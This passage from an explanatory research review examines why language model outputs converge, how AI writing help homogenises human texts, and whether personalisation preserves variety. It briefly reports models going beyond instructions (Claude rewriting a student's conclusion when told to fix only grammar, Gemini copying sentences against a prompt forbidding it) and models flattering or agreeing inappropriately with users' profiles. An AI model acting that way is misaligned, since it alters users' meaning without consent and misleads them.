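Here $q(a)$ is the estimated probability of answer $a$ among the other models' answers, so each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Scores ranged from 1.0 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Of the 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

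### Where the sameness comes from

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. Pretraining produces a base model that continues text, supervised fine-tuning trains that model on example answers to instructions, and preference training comes last. Researchers disagree about which stage makes the outputs alike.

Much of the earlier work blamed preference training. Studies that Parikh reviews found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety, and one of them located the loss of variety within a model at the preference stage. The mathematics shows how this could happen. This kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and in theory the best result is

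$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before this stage, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has two equally likely metaphors, with rewards of 1.0 for the river and 0.8 for the thief, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The river becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the thief, giving it 88% of the answers. A small difference in reward has turned an even split into a strong favourite.

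That difference may not reflect a real difference in quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models matched the ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or people disagreed about them. Training a language model with such a reward model could lead it to favour one answer when people like several equally.

The formula also shows that answers with equal rewards keep their earlier proportions, so an answer that was already more common can stay more common after preference training. Fortier, Chen and West trace the similarity of outputs to the base model in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026). They tested two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and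 the later stages raised it only modestly.

To see whether the fine-tuning examples had caused this, they fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated subjects. The model still showed a clear favourite for four of the five topics they tested, including time. The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic:

- If the extra metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic.
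- If it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the comparison appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it used an implausible comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it. The river remained the favourite for time, with 48% of answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a favourite but cannot introduce one. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, since five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it.

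Base models also favoured particular metaphors without any fine-tuning. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's continuations were varied. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, imitating an assistant, 87% of the continuations compared time to a river. Two other base models favoured a thief instead, so not every favourite was shared by all models.

Parikh's results also support this. In one OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, and barely changed with later training. Before fine-tuning, the model already ranked that answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. "Serendipity" is a partial exception. The base model never produced it in 199 attempts, the fine-tuned model produced it 14% of the time, and later training reduced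 this to 2%.

It is still unclear why base models have these favourites. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that predicting the next token favours common patterns and smooths over unusual ones. But word frequency alone cannot explain the census results. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how often the words appear in ordinary text, the favourite would have made up 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it accounted for only 4 of the 828 vegetables.

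Most plausibly, pretraining creates many of the favourites, supervised fine-tuning makes the model give them reliably, and preference training sometimes strengthens them. The evidence for an early origin comes mainly from open models and short answers, and commercial training may work differently. Choices after pretraining can still matter a great deal. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 built on the same base model scored 1.6 and 3.2 bits in the census, so one gives far less conventional answers than the other.

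### When the same answer is correct

Similar outputs are a problem only when a different answer would be useful. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) divide requests into eight categories according to what should vary between answers.

| Example | What should vary |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
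| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The country |
| Roll a make-believe six-sided dice. | The number |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the answer |
| Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | The solution |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements, such as theme and tone |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The views and suggestions |

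A single variety score doesn't distinguish between these requests. A model would score lower for consistently giving the right number of divisors, and higher for inventing a different reason for Newton's fame each time.

Eleven people judged whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Across 105 pairs, embedding distance correlated with the majority view at about 0.8, but this fell to 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. Model judges given a description of what should vary in each category reached 0.90 or higher. Each category had only 15 pairs, so the figures for individual categories are rough.

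### Essays written with a model's suggestions

Similar outputs need not lead to similar texts, because people can reject or rewrite what a model offers. Padmakumar and He (2023) ran an early test of this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. Each writer wrote without a model, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, on a different topic each time.

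When the writers had a model, they had to request suggestions at least five times per essay, but they could reject them all. They accepted about 70%, and the models supplied about a third of the text. The researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points. They measured how much each list overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1, and grouped similar points to estimate how many were unique.

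| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with other essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Unique key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Overlap was about 8% higher with InstructGPT than without a model, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference between GPT-3 and writing alone was not significant. Since GPT-3 was a base model and InstructGPT had learned from human feedback, Padmakumar and He suggested that such training could reduce variety. But InstructGPT had also been trained to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of fine-tuning.

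The increase in similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, and the passages people wrote themselves did not become more alike. The effect might therefore be larger when a model writes more than a third of an essay.

### When the model writes or edits the whole text

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, letting them decide how much to rely on it. Of these 55, 28 didn't use it or used it only lightly, for example to find information, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

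The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, away from those written without AI. The share of their essays that took no side was also 69% higher, in relative terms, than in the group without AI. Light users' essays were much like those written without AI.

Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who had written alone. Satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to detect the loss of creativity and voice, just as ratings are a poor way to detect sycophancy.

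The experiment cannot show that heavy use caused all these differences. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing different revisions of the same text. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, university students wrote the test's 86 essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the same first drafts and feedback.

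The students' small revisions changed the essays in different directions, while the models made larger revisions that moved the essays in a common direction, regardless of which company had made the model. The models did this even when prompted to make minimal edits. With that prompt, they cut the share of pronouns by 31% to 56%, making the essays less personal, while students revising their own work typically changed the share of any type of word by less than 5%.

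Some edits also changed the argument. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude was instructed to correct only the grammar, but it turned this doubt into a condition for adopting the cars, writing that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough to gain their full advantages.

The evidence for a common direction comes partly from two-dimensional plots, which Schaeffer and colleagues showed can hide much of the variation, but the changes in word use do not depend on those plots. The students also never saw the models' revisions. A real author might have rejected the new conclusion, although the behaviour of heavy users in the first experiment suggests that some people would accept it.

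Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for effects in professional writing by studying peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. A detection tool had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. For about 9,000 papers that each had one AI-generated review and one human review, the researchers compared the two. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were about one point higher on average. These reviews put less emphasis on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. The detector may have made mistakes, but differences between papers cannot explain the gap, because each pair of reviews concerned the same paper. If more reviewers used AI in this way, the criteria that a shared model emphasises could begin to affect which research gets published.

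### Some writers have further to move

An average across all users can hide that one group is changing more than another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared 60 people in India with 58 in the United States. They randomly assigned people in each country to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey after the cursor whenever the writer paused. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

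The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had suggestions. Some of the change was in what they wrote about, such as Western foods. But even when they wrote about Indian food and festivals, they began to describe them as an outsider might. The suggestions saved time for both groups, but more for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people whose culture is further from the model's defaults must do more work to get the same benefit.

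The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI, and two countries cannot represent all Western and non-Western writing. Unlike a chatbot, the autocomplete tool also did not let participants describe their background or ask for a different style. They could only accept a suggestion, reject it or keep typing.

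## Does personalisation make different people's texts more alike or more varied?

Personalisation can keep people's texts more varied than a shared model would if the system learns each person's style. Recent models have been poor at learning style, and personalisation can also narrow the range of texts that one person produces. The argument that personalisation preserves variety is mainly mathematical. In the most relevant experiment on a written task, the work of people who used a personalised assistant was about as similar to each other's as the work of people who used a generic one.

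### Writers and assistants that learn from each other

Thejaswi and colleagues represent a writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as the probability that she uses a contraction where one would fit. Each time she works with an assistant, her style moves towards a mix of the style she prefers and the assistant's style. The assistant may learn from her texts, from everyone's texts or from neither.

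Whether people's texts become more alike or more varied depends mainly on two numbers between 0 and 1. Conformity, $\lambda$, is the weight a writer gives to the assistant's style. At 0 she ignores it, and at 1 she aims to copy it. The degree of personalisation, $\rho$, is the share of the assistant's learning that comes from the writer's own texts, and the rest comes from the average of all users' texts.

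Let $p_i$ be the current style of writer $i$, $r_i$ her preferred style, $q_i$ her assistant's style and $P$ the average style of all writers. Each round has two steps:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,p_i + \alpha\,[(1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q_i]$$

$$q_i \leftarrow \beta\,q_i + (1-\beta)\,[\rho\,p_i + (1-\rho)\,P]$$

Here $\alpha$ is how quickly the writer adapts, and $\beta$ is how much of its old style the assistant keeps. They affect how long the process takes but not where it ends. Once the styles stop changing, $p_i = (1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q_i$ and $q_i = \rho p_i + (1-\rho)P$. Putting the second equation into the first and subtracting the result for another writer, $j$, removes the average $P$ and leaves

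$$p_i - p_j = \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}\,(r_i - r_j)$$

The fraction is the share of the original difference between two writers that remains, assuming that everyone conforms to the same degree and nobody copies the assistant completely.

Suppose the only two users are the analyst, who prefers contractions in 80% of the places where one would fit, and her colleague, who prefers them in 30%. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is 0.6.

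| What the assistant learns from | Analyst | Colleague | Share of the difference that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (it always uses contractions 10% of the time) | 38% | 18% | 0.40 |
| Both users equally ($\rho = 0$) | 65% | 45% | 0.40 |
| Half the user, half the average ($\rho = 0.5$) | 69% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Only the user ($\rho = 1$) | 80% | 30% | 1 |

Two writers' texts differ more when each writer has a personalised assistant than when they share one. A shared assistant that learns from its users moves closer to their average style, but it leaves the two writers' texts as similar to each other as a fixed assistant does.

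Partial personalisation restores less than a proportional share of the difference between people's texts. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5, halfway to full personalisation, recovers only 17 of the 60 percentage points of difference that the shared assistant removed. The shortfall is larger when people conform more. With $\lambda = 0.9$, only 18% of the difference survives at $\rho = 0.5$, and 53% at $\rho = 0.9$.

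Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten stylistic features and varying levels of conformity. They measured variety by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, which is 0 when two styles are identical. It began at about 0.175, and after 200 rounds it was 0.057 with no personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation. At $\rho = 2/3$ it settled at about 0.095, only a third of the way from the result with no personalisation to the result with full personalisation. The researchers drew the styles and conformity levels at random and did not calibrate them to data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how much variety real writers would keep.

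In the mathematical model, personalisation also can never reduce the surviving share below its level with a shared assistant, because the assistant is assumed to learn the writer's style correctly and the writer's preferences are assumed never to change.

### Why writers may conform too much

So far, conformity has been a fixed number, but people partly choose how far to adopt an assistant's style. Thejaswi and colleagues treat this choice as a game in which three things matter to each writer. She gains clarity and polish by moving towards the assistant's style (with value $b$), pays a cost for leaving her own style ($c$), and benefits from being different from other writers ($\theta$). If these values are the same for everyone and $b$ is more than twice $\theta$, the conformity that each writer chooses and the level that would be best for the group are

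$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c} \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

The group's formula subtracts $\theta$ twice because a distinctive writer also makes everyone else more distinctive by contrast. She has no reason to count that benefit when she decides how to write. With $b = 3$ and $c = \theta = 1$, each writer chooses a conformity of 0.67, but all of them would be better off if everyone chose 0.5. Variety, measured by squared differences, would then be 2.25 times as high. If $b$ falls to 2, everyone still chooses 0.5, although the group would do best if nobody conformed.

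A writer who refuses to conform can still suffer this loss. If everyone else moves towards the assistant's style, her style has fewer different styles to contrast with.

Convergence is simply useful when nobody gains from being distinctive. If $\theta = 0$, the two formulas are the same, and writers conform exactly as much as they should. This may be true of nurses' handover notes, since a reader looking for a patient's allergies benefits from finding them in the same place every time, whereas wedding vows probably gain from being distinctive. The same text can contain both kinds of feature, so a journal might reasonably want uniform statistical reporting and varied arguments.

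The result depends on a simplifying assumption that the ways each writer differs from the assistant's style are unrelated to the ways other writers do. When writers share a habit, one writer's conformity can sometimes make another more distinctive. For example, if two colleagues both joke in their emails and the one who jokes less stops, the other stands out more. The calculation also leaves out readers, who may value variety even when writers don't, which would make the best level of conformity even lower.

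Thejaswi and colleagues solved the game only for a fixed shared assistant, so their result does not show that personalisation would remove the problem. Personalisation might do so if the assistant could make the analyst's own style clearer. But if her director or a journal's reviewers reward the standard style, she would still have a reason to ask for it, and a well-personalised assistant would provide it.

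### What if preferred styles change?

In the mathematical model, writers' styles stay different because each writer is pulled towards a fixed preference. Even in the simulation with personalised assistants, variety fell at first because all the assistants started with the same style. It partly recovered as the assistants learned and writers drifted back towards the styles they preferred.

That recovery would be weaker if people came to prefer the way they were already writing. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\rho$ is 0.5, 57% of the difference remains after one round. If the writers then come to prefer their new styles, the process starts again from this smaller difference, leaving 33% of the original difference after two rounds and 19% after three. Personalisation would then slow the convergence without stopping it, unless the assistant learned only from the individual writer.

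Nobody seems to have measured whether using an assistant changes people's taste in style. Experiments with opinionated assistants show that suggestions can influence people's views and topics within one session, so they could plausibly change stylistic taste too. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues also accepted their edited drafts as representative of their style, which suggests that people may have fairly loose preferences about much of what makes their writing recognisable.

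### Can models imitate ordinary writers?

Personalisation can preserve a writer's style only if the model can reproduce it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using texts by 400 people: journalists, employees of the energy company Enron, bloggers and Reddit users. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then wrote a new version of that text. Software trained to recognise authors judged whether the new version and the original were by the same person. The table shows how often it judged that they were, as a range across models. Only four of the models were also tested without samples.

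| | News | Emails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 93–94% | 85–86% | 49–57% | 8–10% |
| Summary and five samples | 95–97% | 96–97% | 50–66% | 17–21% |

The models did almost as well on news without seeing any of the journalist's writing, so their success there is weak evidence that they can imitate a person's style. They were probably drawing on the subject matter and the conventions of news. Blogs leave more room for individual style, and the models failed on them about four times in five, even with writing samples.

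Varying the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, the software's top five guesses included the real author for 36% of imitations, down from 69%. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that such samples are too alike to show the range of a person's style. This matters for personalisation because many memory systems retrieve past texts on similar subjects.

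In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) repeated the exercise with six models from late 2025. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent, which should have made imitation easier. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked it to review a different type of product in the same style. They then converted the texts into vectors designed to capture authorship and measured the distance between them. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the person's own reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

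| | Average distance | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews by the same person | 0.197 | |
| Two reviews by different people | 0.371 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

GPT 5.2 Pro also never succeeded. Except for Gemini's, the models' imitations were on average at least as far from the target as a random stranger's review. A longer prompt with detailed style advice made little difference to most models.

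Gemini's better result came largely from copying. Its reviews contained around 700 sentences that matched the samples word for word, even when the prompt forbade copying. When the researchers split each person's own reviews into two sets, they found 58 exact matches between the sets. Reusing a user's sentences keeps her texts different from other people's, but it also makes them repetitive.

Each model also had a recognisable style. A classifier correctly identified whether a text came from a person or from one of the six models about 87% of the time. The models imitated people with a very consistent style more closely, but having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Most people write less consistently than these reviewers did, so models might imitate them even less well. Newer models may do better than those of 2025. Both studies also relied on samples in the prompt rather than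 training a model for each person.

However, an assistant can imitate writers badly without making their texts more alike. If it exaggerates one user's jokes and another's formality, it gets both styles wrong but keeps them distinct. In a two-dimensional plot of the reviews, the imitations by Gemini, Claude and the GPT models were spread about as widely as the human texts. Such plots can be misleading, and neither study directly measured how similar the imitations of different people were to one another.

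Some of the variety that samples produce may also come from the type of text provided more than from the person. In the experiment by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, a participant who provided a creative story received suggestions full of metaphors, while one who provided a science grant proposal received suggestions about algorithms and improvements. The two might have received similar suggestions if both had provided a story.

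### How personalisation can make texts alike

The mathematical model gives a rough idea of what poor imitation would cost. Suppose the assistant learns only from the individual writer but captures just a share $v$ of what makes her style different, and falls back on a common style for the rest. The share of the difference between writers that survives is then

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-v\rho\lambda}$$

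With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\rho = 1$, capturing all of each writer's individuality preserves all of the difference between writers, but capturing half preserves only 57%. Capturing a quarter preserves 47%, little more than the 40% preserved with a shared assistant. Several common ways of learning about users are likely to make $v$ small.

**Learning from edits.** People keep much of a draft when they edit it, so those who start from similar drafts tend to end up with similar texts. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, different people's edited texts were about 0.7 standard deviations less alike than the model's drafts, but still about 1.4 standard deviations more alike than texts that people wrote alone. A participant's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to her own unassisted writing. A system that learned her style from her edited text would therefore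 also learn much of the style that the edited texts share.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The model's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, by embedding-based measures, than the texts people submitted. In 19 of 28 tests, the submissions were still significantly more alike than texts written without AI. When people edited short stories, they varied the wording more successfully than the narrative structure. A profile based on those edits might include the model's usual plot along with the writer's favourite adjectives, as if both were her own preferences.

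**Sorting users into types.** A developer might save money by assigning every user to one of a few profiles, such as "brief and direct" or "warm and detailed". Two users with the same profile have the same assistant, so with $\lambda = 0.6$ they keep only 40% of their original difference, just as they would without personalisation. Users with different profiles keep more of their difference. With five equally common profiles, about four pairs of users in five have different profiles, so the average difference across all pairs could stay high even if texts by users with the same profile become hard to tell apart.

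A system such as CIPHER, which favours widely used preferences, could produce types without anyone planning them.

**Borrowing from similar users.** When a system borrows examples from similar users, as in the tests by Zollo and colleagues, those users get some of the same examples. If their finished texts then serve as examples for the next user, the group could converge on a common style. Borrowing is most useful for new users, but they are also the users for whom the system has the least information about how they differ from the people it borrows from.

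These problems reduce the benefit of personalisation, but five types of assistant still preserve more differences between users than a single shared model does. To make people's texts more alike than a generic assistant would, personalisation would probably have to make people rely on the assistant more. This could well happen, because personalisation raised the share of the text that came from the model in both of the experiments on ownership.

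In the mathematical model, heavier reliance would mean higher conformity. If a generic assistant has $\lambda = 0.4$, 60% of the difference between writers remains. If a half-personalised one ($\rho = 0.5$) is so convenient that $\lambda$ rises to 0.7, only 46% remains. People's finished texts become more alike, even though the personalised drafts suit each user better.

### Variety between users and within one user's texts

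Even if personalisation keeps users different from one another, each user's texts may become more repetitive. Statisticians can separate the two effects because the total variance of a set of texts is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{variance between users' averages} + \text{average variance within users}$$

Suppose the analyst writes two notes, with average sentence lengths of 7 and 11 words, and her colleague writes two with averages of 9 and 13. Her average is 9 and his is 11, so each is one word from the joint average of 10, and the variance between users is 1. Each note is two words above or below its writer's own average, so the variance within users is 4 and the total variance is 5.

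Now suppose that personalised assistants learn that she likes short sentences and he likes long ones, and apply these preferences every time.

| Variance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between users | 1 | 3 |
| Within users | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

Comparing only the users' averages would show three times as much variety as before. Comparing all the notes together would show less, and comparing only the analyst's notes would show much less. A claim that personalisation increases variety is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the variety is between users' averages, across all texts, or within one user's texts.

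Researchers who build personalised systems have begun to take this into account. *From Personal to Collective* (2025) measures the variety of each user's outputs separately. It groups a user's generated texts into clusters and calculates the entropy of their distribution, scaled from 0 (all texts in one cluster) to 1 (texts spread evenly across clusters). *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which presents a personalisation method, leaves the problem to future work, but notes that a model should not settle on one narrow pattern when a user may have several plausible preferences or styles.

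A loss of variety within one user's texts is not always harmful. An analyst may want all her notes to look the same. The loss matters more when she is looking for ideas or options, as in the tests of preference narrowing.

### Choices that agents make for people

The clearest evidence of this trade-off comes from choices rather than texts. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o was asked 50 times to choose between two pages that the person already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's personality and interests based on past status updates.

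The researchers compared the agents' picks with a random choice from the same pairs. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (choosing less popular pages) | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Range of followers' psychological profiles | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Both agents favoured popular pages, but the personalised agent favoured them less. The personalised agent also narrowed each user's choices more. The effects are small, and random choice is a demanding standard for variety, since people choosing for themselves would have favourites too.

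In a second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, so the agents' choices could be compared with people's own. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, which is unsurprising because it had no information about its users. The personalised agent, which received a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, made choices that were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own, possibly because it exaggerated their tastes.

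Compared with choosing at random from the catalogue, the personalised agent again narrowed each person's range of topics more than the generic agent did (by 0.43 standard deviations, against 0.12). According to Matz and colleagues, the results also suggest that agents narrow choices more when they make them one at a time, and when their information about the user comes from the same domain as the choice, such as past films when choosing a film.

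Distinctiveness in these studies means choosing unpopular things, which is not quite the same as users differing from one another, since a thousand people could all receive the same obscure podcast. The studies also tested agents that choose on someone's behalf, so users had no chance to reject a suggestion, whereas writers can.

### The closest experiment on writing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to generic or personalised writing assistance and then measured how similar their styles became. *PersonaMail* argues that generic assistance erases a writer's casualness, humour and cultural references, but its tests did not compare emails across writers. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon randomly assigned people to provide a style sample or not, but focused on ownership and quality.

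The closest test concerns the content of people's texts. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) had 331 people write a marketing campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat. Participants first completed personality and creativity tests and answered an AI interviewer's questions about their work. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a generic assistant, one with that person's own profile, or one with another participant's profile. All three assistants were based on GPT-4o.

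A model extracted the main themes of each campaign, and the researchers scored each campaign by how far its themes were from the average of all campaigns. A higher score means more unusual content. The score ignores wording, so it cannot show whether people's styles became more alike.

| | Distance from the average campaign |
|---|---|
| Generic assistant | 53.7 |
| Participant's own profile | 52.3 |
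| Another participant's profile | 56.5 |
| AI alone (100 campaigns) | 31.8 |

The margin of error for each group is about ±5.5, so the three assistants did not differ detectably. Having a person involved made far more difference than personalisation did. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the assistants made people's campaigns more alike. Everyone also received the same initial idea, which may have made the campaigns more similar.

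Kelley and colleagues nevertheless describe personalisation as a way to counteract homogenisation. They base this on the campaigns that a model rated in the top third for quality. Among these, campaigns by people with their own profile scored 20.5 points higher for unusual content than those written with the generic assistant. This comparison is weaker than the one between the full groups because personalisation also raised the average quality of campaigns, so the people who reached the top third with a personalised assistant may have differed from those who reached it with a generic one.

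Using another participant's profile was also associated with a gain of 15.5 points in the top third. If a stranger's profile works nearly as well as the user's own, the benefit may come from giving the assistant specific material rather than from fitting it to the user. A developer who wanted more varied campaigns could then get much of the benefit by adding different background information to each person's prompt, without collecting personal data.

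## How can a system adapt to its users without these harms?

A system can avoid many of these harms if it adapts its style freely but changes the substance of an answer only when the user asks or a fact about the user calls for it. It can also show users what it has guessed about them, discard old guesses and check uncertain ones. In tests, these measures have usually recovered only part of what personalisation lost, and some have made the system less useful.

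### Let preferences govern style but not stance

A developer could sort every stored preference by type and apply a different rule to each type. The system would apply preferences about style, such as short sentences, as soon as it inferred them. It would apply preferences about stance only if the user had stated them and given a reason. Preferences about what to include need an intermediate rule. The system could leave out material it knows is useless to the user because of a fact about them, but it would mention any omission the user might not expect.

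After fifty deletions, the analyst's assistant could shorten her notes without asking. It would still include the cost of the switch until she gave a reason to omit it, such as "my director has the limitations in an appendix, so leave them out". It would then apply that preference only to notes for that director.

One comparison of nine models suggested that personalisation can make a model warmer without changing its judgement. But a rule about stored preferences does not remove flattery that the shared model already produces.

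A cautious system would inconvenience users whose edits are hard to classify. If a user deleted "probably", the system would treat the deletion as a matter of stance and keep using the word. Some users would then have to delete it many times or explain why.

### Show users what the system has inferred

A useful profile page would list each preference with its origin, such as "you said this on 3 March" or "inferred from 12 edits", and let the user change or delete it. If the software rebuilds the profile from old conversations, it may infer a deleted preference again, so it has to record that the user rejected it.

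Corrections can help a great deal, as Li and colleagues found when they added a single sentence about a changed preference, and GhostWriter's users were willing to make corrections. But most of the chatbot users whom Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied had not known about their stored memories, and a page for correcting memories only helps users who open it.

Checking a profile also takes work, and Kirk and colleagues warn that the effort of personalising a model can become unpaid labour for the company that sells it. It may fall most heavily on minority communities, because the defaults suit them least. Users would have less to do if the system showed each guess next to the draft it affected, rather than on a separate page they had to maintain. A line such as "limitations left out, based on past edits" with an undo button would let the analyst correct the guess when it matters.

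### Keep the profile out of factual questions

If a question has the same correct answer for everyone, the system can answer it without the user's profile. Withholding the profile should prevent the extra agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when models had a matching profile, although models also agreed inappropriately without one.

Deciding which questions need personal information is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask 1,000 factual questions and the answers to 50 depend on a fact about the user. Suppose also that a filter withholds the user's profile from 90% of the questions that don't need it, but also from 20% of those that do. The filter keeps irrelevant details out of 855 answers and removes a necessary fact from 10. If one of those 10 people is pregnant and asks about a painkiller, that mistake could outweigh many small improvements. A developer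 could reduce the danger by keeping a short list of safety facts, such as allergies and pregnancy, available for every question.

Real filters have shown the same trade-off. Those tested by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang, Liu and August reduced the use of irrelevant details, but often lost personal information that mattered. Changing what a memory stores may lose less, since the best change that Bensal and colleagues made to Mem0 did not lower recall.

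A system could also use the profile only after it has reached a conclusion. If a user believes vaccines cause autism, the model would first answer the question without the profile, then use the profile to choose which misunderstanding to explain. This takes two passes, so it is slower and more expensive.

### Let old guesses expire

A system can give each inferred preference a weight that falls with age. If $t$ is the number of days since the last good evidence for the preference and $h$ is its half-life, the weight is

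$$w = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a hypothetical half-life of 90 days, a guess keeps half its weight after three months and about 6% after a year. If the system ignores guesses below 20% of their original weight, it stops using this one after about seven months.

A system should renew a guess about a user only when it gets evidence that doesn't depend on that guess, such as a new instruction or a text the user wrote alone. If every unedited draft renewed the guess that shaped it, no guess would ever expire. The choice of which evidence to accept therefore matters more than the exact half-life.

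OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, a model following the spec should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also weigh the usefulness of stored information against the risk that it is out of date.

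The evidence for expiry is indirect. *VitaBench 2.0* showed the benefit of keeping a summary up to date but did not test removing preferences after a fixed time. Expiry also discards preferences that have not changed, which would annoy a user who has to restate them twice a year. For preferences that affect many drafts, the system could ask the user to confirm them before they expire.

### Offer alternatives now and then

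A system that always uses its best guess about the user's preferences cannot detect when the guess is wrong. It can learn more by occasionally writing a draft differently, or by showing two versions and letting the user choose.

The analyst's openings illustrate the possible benefits and drawbacks of this. In the earlier calculation, she wanted the conclusion first in 60% of her notes but checked only one note in four, and the system learned from every note, checked or not. The table compares that system with two alternatives after five months, using the same invented numbers.

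| What the system does | Drafts that open with the conclusion | Finished notes that do | Drafts with an opening she didn't want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from every note | 98% | 88% | 40% |
| Learns from every note, but picks the opening of one draft in five at random | 82% | 76% | 44% |
| Learns only from notes she checked | 69% | 67% | 46% |

Both alternatives keep the second opening in use, but they also make slightly more mistakes. These mistakes are worthwhile only if the system learns from the user's choices when she wants each opening, for instance that notes for new readers should start with the background. If it just keeps mixing the two, her drafts will be more varied but worse.

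A side-by-side choice is better evidence of a user's preferences than a draft the user left unedited, because the user has to look at both versions. Reading both takes time, though, so it makes sense to offer the choice rarely.

For lists of ideas, the system could add an option from outside the user's usual range. Prompting alone had limited success when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to increase variety and when Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to recover useful options that personalisation had removed.

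### Ask when an edit has two readings

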